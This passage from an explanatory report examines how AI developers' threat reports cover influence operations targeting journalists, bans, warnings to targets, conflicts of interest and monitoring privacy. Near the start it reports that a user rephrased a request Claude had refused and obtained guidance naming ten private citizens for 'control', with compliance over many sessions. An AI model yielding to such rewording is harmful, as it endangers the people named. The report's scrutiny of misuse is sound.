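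Users can also reword a request. In another Chinese case, Claude refused to write a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". Anthropic acknowledges that the model complied over many sessions in a related case.

The companies' reports leave some doubt about who sponsored the campaigns. The phrase "associated with Chinese law enforcement" describes a person and does not establish who gave the orders, although the progress reports suggest an official programme. In the Emirati case, Anthropic found a planning file that named senior officials as the intended readers, but it could not confirm that any of the files on journalists reached them. Its "high confidence" may rest on unpublished evidence.

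### Operations that pose as journalists

Some operations invent journalists instead of attacking them. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described an Iranian network it called "Bogus Bylines". The operators used ChatGPT to revise articles about the US-Iran conflict and to write pitches to editors under seven false names.

Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers, but that figure doesn't measure how many people saw an article. OpenAI traced the accounts to Iran without naming a person or organisation.

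Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reports that one of the false names, "Michael Harrison", had already surfaced in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. The network was still publishing in October, so exposing the name on one platform had not warned enough editors.

In similar cases, Anthropic found that a French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites with invented reporters, and a Chinese network created X accounts that posed as journalists. These operations deceive editors and readers and may make editors more suspicious of unknown freelancers. But they don't single out a real reporter for abuse, so counting them as synthetic harassment would inflate the total.

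### Do government supporters at home appear in the reports?

The campaign against Julia Mengolini came from people in her own country who supported its president. Such campaigns are almost absent from the developers' reports. Anthropic's September report and OpenAI's reports of June 2025 and February, June and October 2026 describe 23 influence operations. Only two involved people inside a country promoting its government without a proven official role, and neither operation attacked journalists.

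One is the Kenyan tweet-writer. Anthropic found no evidence of government involvement but thought the work was "plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition". The mix of politics and shop advertising fits what the Kenyan insider John told Amnesty International.

The other is Comm&Sense, a marketing company in the Philippines, whose staff used ChatGPT to write thousands of comments, many praising President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. or criticising his vice-president. OpenAI refers to a "presumed current client" but doesn't name one. The comments OpenAI found had little effect. Several hundred appeared under one news report that attracted about 23,000 comments.

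In two more of the 23 cases, foreigners promoted a sitting government to its own citizens. A Turkish technology company built a network of about 1,000 fake accounts aimed at Malaysia and received a request for a million artificial views for the prime minister. Its users also produced false dossiers on an opposition politician and on civil-society groups. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-run operation supported the president.

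Domestic supporters may really be scarce, but the way the companies work would make them seem scarce even if they weren't. OpenAI does not allow access from China or Russia, and Anthropic blocks Iran, so users there break a rule just by connecting. A Milei supporter in Buenos Aires who writes about Argentine politics in Spanish looks like any other customer. If he makes one fake of a reporter, he also doesn't make the bulk requests that reveal a professional operation.

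The companies may also hesitate to accuse citizens of manipulating public debate when they are expressing sincere opinions, even ugly ones. A fake nude breaks the rules no matter who made it, but a company that bans an account over one image would probably never publish a case study about it.

Text is easier to study than images, too. Claude does not generate pictures, so Anthropic could see the 1,500 image descriptions that the man in Bangladesh requested but not the images he presumably made from them elsewhere. OpenAI has image models, and it traced some cartoons from ChatGPT to X. But a user can make fake nudes of a reporter with a nudification app without using either company's products. Google's January 2025 report on misuse of Gemini doesn't fill the gap, because it groups findings by country and describes few individual operations.

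### How the companies choose their cases

Anthropic states that its cases are "the most notable and novel" it has found, not typical misuse. They are therefore no basis for estimating how often people use chatbots to target journalists, or whether China does so more than India.

AI companies' own interests may also influence which campaigns they expose. OpenAI's June 2026 report focused on Chinese posts that criticised American data centres and on accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to expose a foreign campaign, but it also had a commercial interest in exposing this one. Most of the posts drew little or no engagement. The report covers the attempted harassment of Li Ying and other Chinese commentators in a few sentences.

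This selection makes the reports a poor source of statistics, but it doesn't make the individual cases false. OpenAI reproduced posts that matched its users' chats, and outsiders can compare some of its claims with public accounts. Readers have to rely more on OpenAI's word for claims about private chats and sponsors. An independent auditor who could inspect a sample of published and unpublished cases would help with both problems.

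### What happens after a ban

A ban can interrupt a campaign while its organisers are still preparing it, but they may continue elsewhere. Comm&Sense apparently tried several times to return to ChatGPT. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's work on such threats, told Axios that some users had moved to open models when the company's safeguards got in their way (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, 2026).

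Banning a user may achieve little once the software exists. A consultant used Claude to help build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic banned him, but the ban didn't affect the platform, which ran on the government's own computers with other models. Malian security services have detained journalists, so the platform matters to the press even though nobody made a deepfake.

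Sharing information can make a ban more useful. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI warned it about a user who had returned to ChatGPT after being banned. A lead from Meta started one of OpenAI's Russian investigations, and researchers at All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, alerted Anthropic to the operation in the Central African Republic. Meta, in turn, used OpenAI's data to confirm that an Instagram account had an Iranian link, according to OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024).

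Anthropic publishes lists of web domains, accounts and other traces that researchers can look for. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* argues that AI developers should report on a regular schedule, as social media companies learned to do. Regular reports would give journalists leads and make it harder for developers to publish only when it suits them, though developers could still leave cases out.

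The targets seem to be the last people developers tell about a campaign. Anthropic writes that it shares intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate, but its account of the plan against the Uyghur Post's journalists does not mention warning them. OpenAI likewise does not mention contacting Hui Bo or the other dissidents its user discussed. Either company may have contacted the targets privately.

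A warning that someone planned to file thousands of false complaints against her would let a reporter alert the platform, save her posts and tell her editor before her account disappeared. Apple and Google already warn users they suspect are targets of government hacking. This is harder for AI developers because the target is usually not their customer, and a name in a prompt may be misspelt or shared by several people. But a developer can easily find a named journalist's newsroom, or ask a press-freedom group to pass on the warning.

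Warnings also carry risks. A mistaken warning would frighten someone needlessly, and one sent too early could tip off the attackers. Developers could limit warnings to cases where a user has identified a real person and taken a concrete step towards harming them, such as finding their home address or scheduling false complaints.

### When the government is a customer or a regulator

Governments buy AI, regulate it and approve the data centres it needs, so a developer that accuses one may harm its own business. In mid-2025, for example, the American defence department awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI and Anthropic attribute none of the 23 influence operations to the American government or an American party.

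American officials might use other tools, or might not run such operations on these models, so the companies' silence is not evidence of a cover-up. But the public would see the same silence if a company had found something and decided not to publish it. There is similar uncertainty about the Emirati operation, which Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI announced a large data-centre project in that country in 2025. It may never have encountered the network, and nothing suggests that it withheld findings, but readers know only what the company chose to publish.

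The operator in the Malaysian case sought a contract with the national communications regulator, which is responsible for policing online abuse. The contract would have made the regulator a client of a company that sold fake accounts, but Anthropic found no evidence that the operator got it.

Sharing data with "authorities" is also dangerous when those authorities are suspects. A developer that found a ministry's contractor attacking a reporter should not send its evidence to that ministry's police, but could send it to an independent prosecutor, the platform or a foreign partner. Neither company has published a rule for such cases. A useful rule would let the investigators decide whether to publish their findings, without needing approval from the staff who sell to governments. It would also require the company to disclose any contract with a government it investigates.

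### Does monitoring expose journalists too?

The systems that find harassers can also expose reporters. Suppose a journalist investigating an attack on a colleague uploads 400 abusive posts and asks a model to group the accounts by political leaning and identify which ones belong to officials. Anthropic describes surveillance contractors who asked Claude to do much the same with batches of posts. A filter might flag both requests, and an employee would then read the journalist's notes, perhaps including the name of a source.

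The threat reports quote users' private plans and staff reviews, which shows how much investigators can read. Stored chats may also end up in court. In 2025, an American judge hearing a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted.

A broader objection is about who sets the rules. A critic quoted by the American radio station WDBO complained of "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. A company that decides which political persuasion counts as manipulation has considerable power over speech, even if its first targets are police propagandists.

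The companies' main answer is that software does most of the monitoring. In 2024, Anthropic researchers described Clio, a system that removes personal details from conversations and groups the conversations by subject, so that staff can spot patterns without reading individual chats. OpenAI offers some business customers the option not to have their requests stored. A large newspaper might qualify, but a freelancer with an ordinary subscription probably would not.

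These measures reduce the exposure but don't remove it. Clio can show that many users are asking for insults about a reporter, but to ban the right account, someone eventually has to look at what that user wrote. A company that stores nothing for certain customers will also find it harder to investigate a public-relations firm among them. Developers could reduce the harm of mistakes by letting journalists appeal quickly to a person, deleting wrongly flagged material and publishing how often staff read flagged chats.

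For the most sensitive material, a reporter can run an open-weight model on her own computer, as the police units described in OpenAI's February report apparently did.
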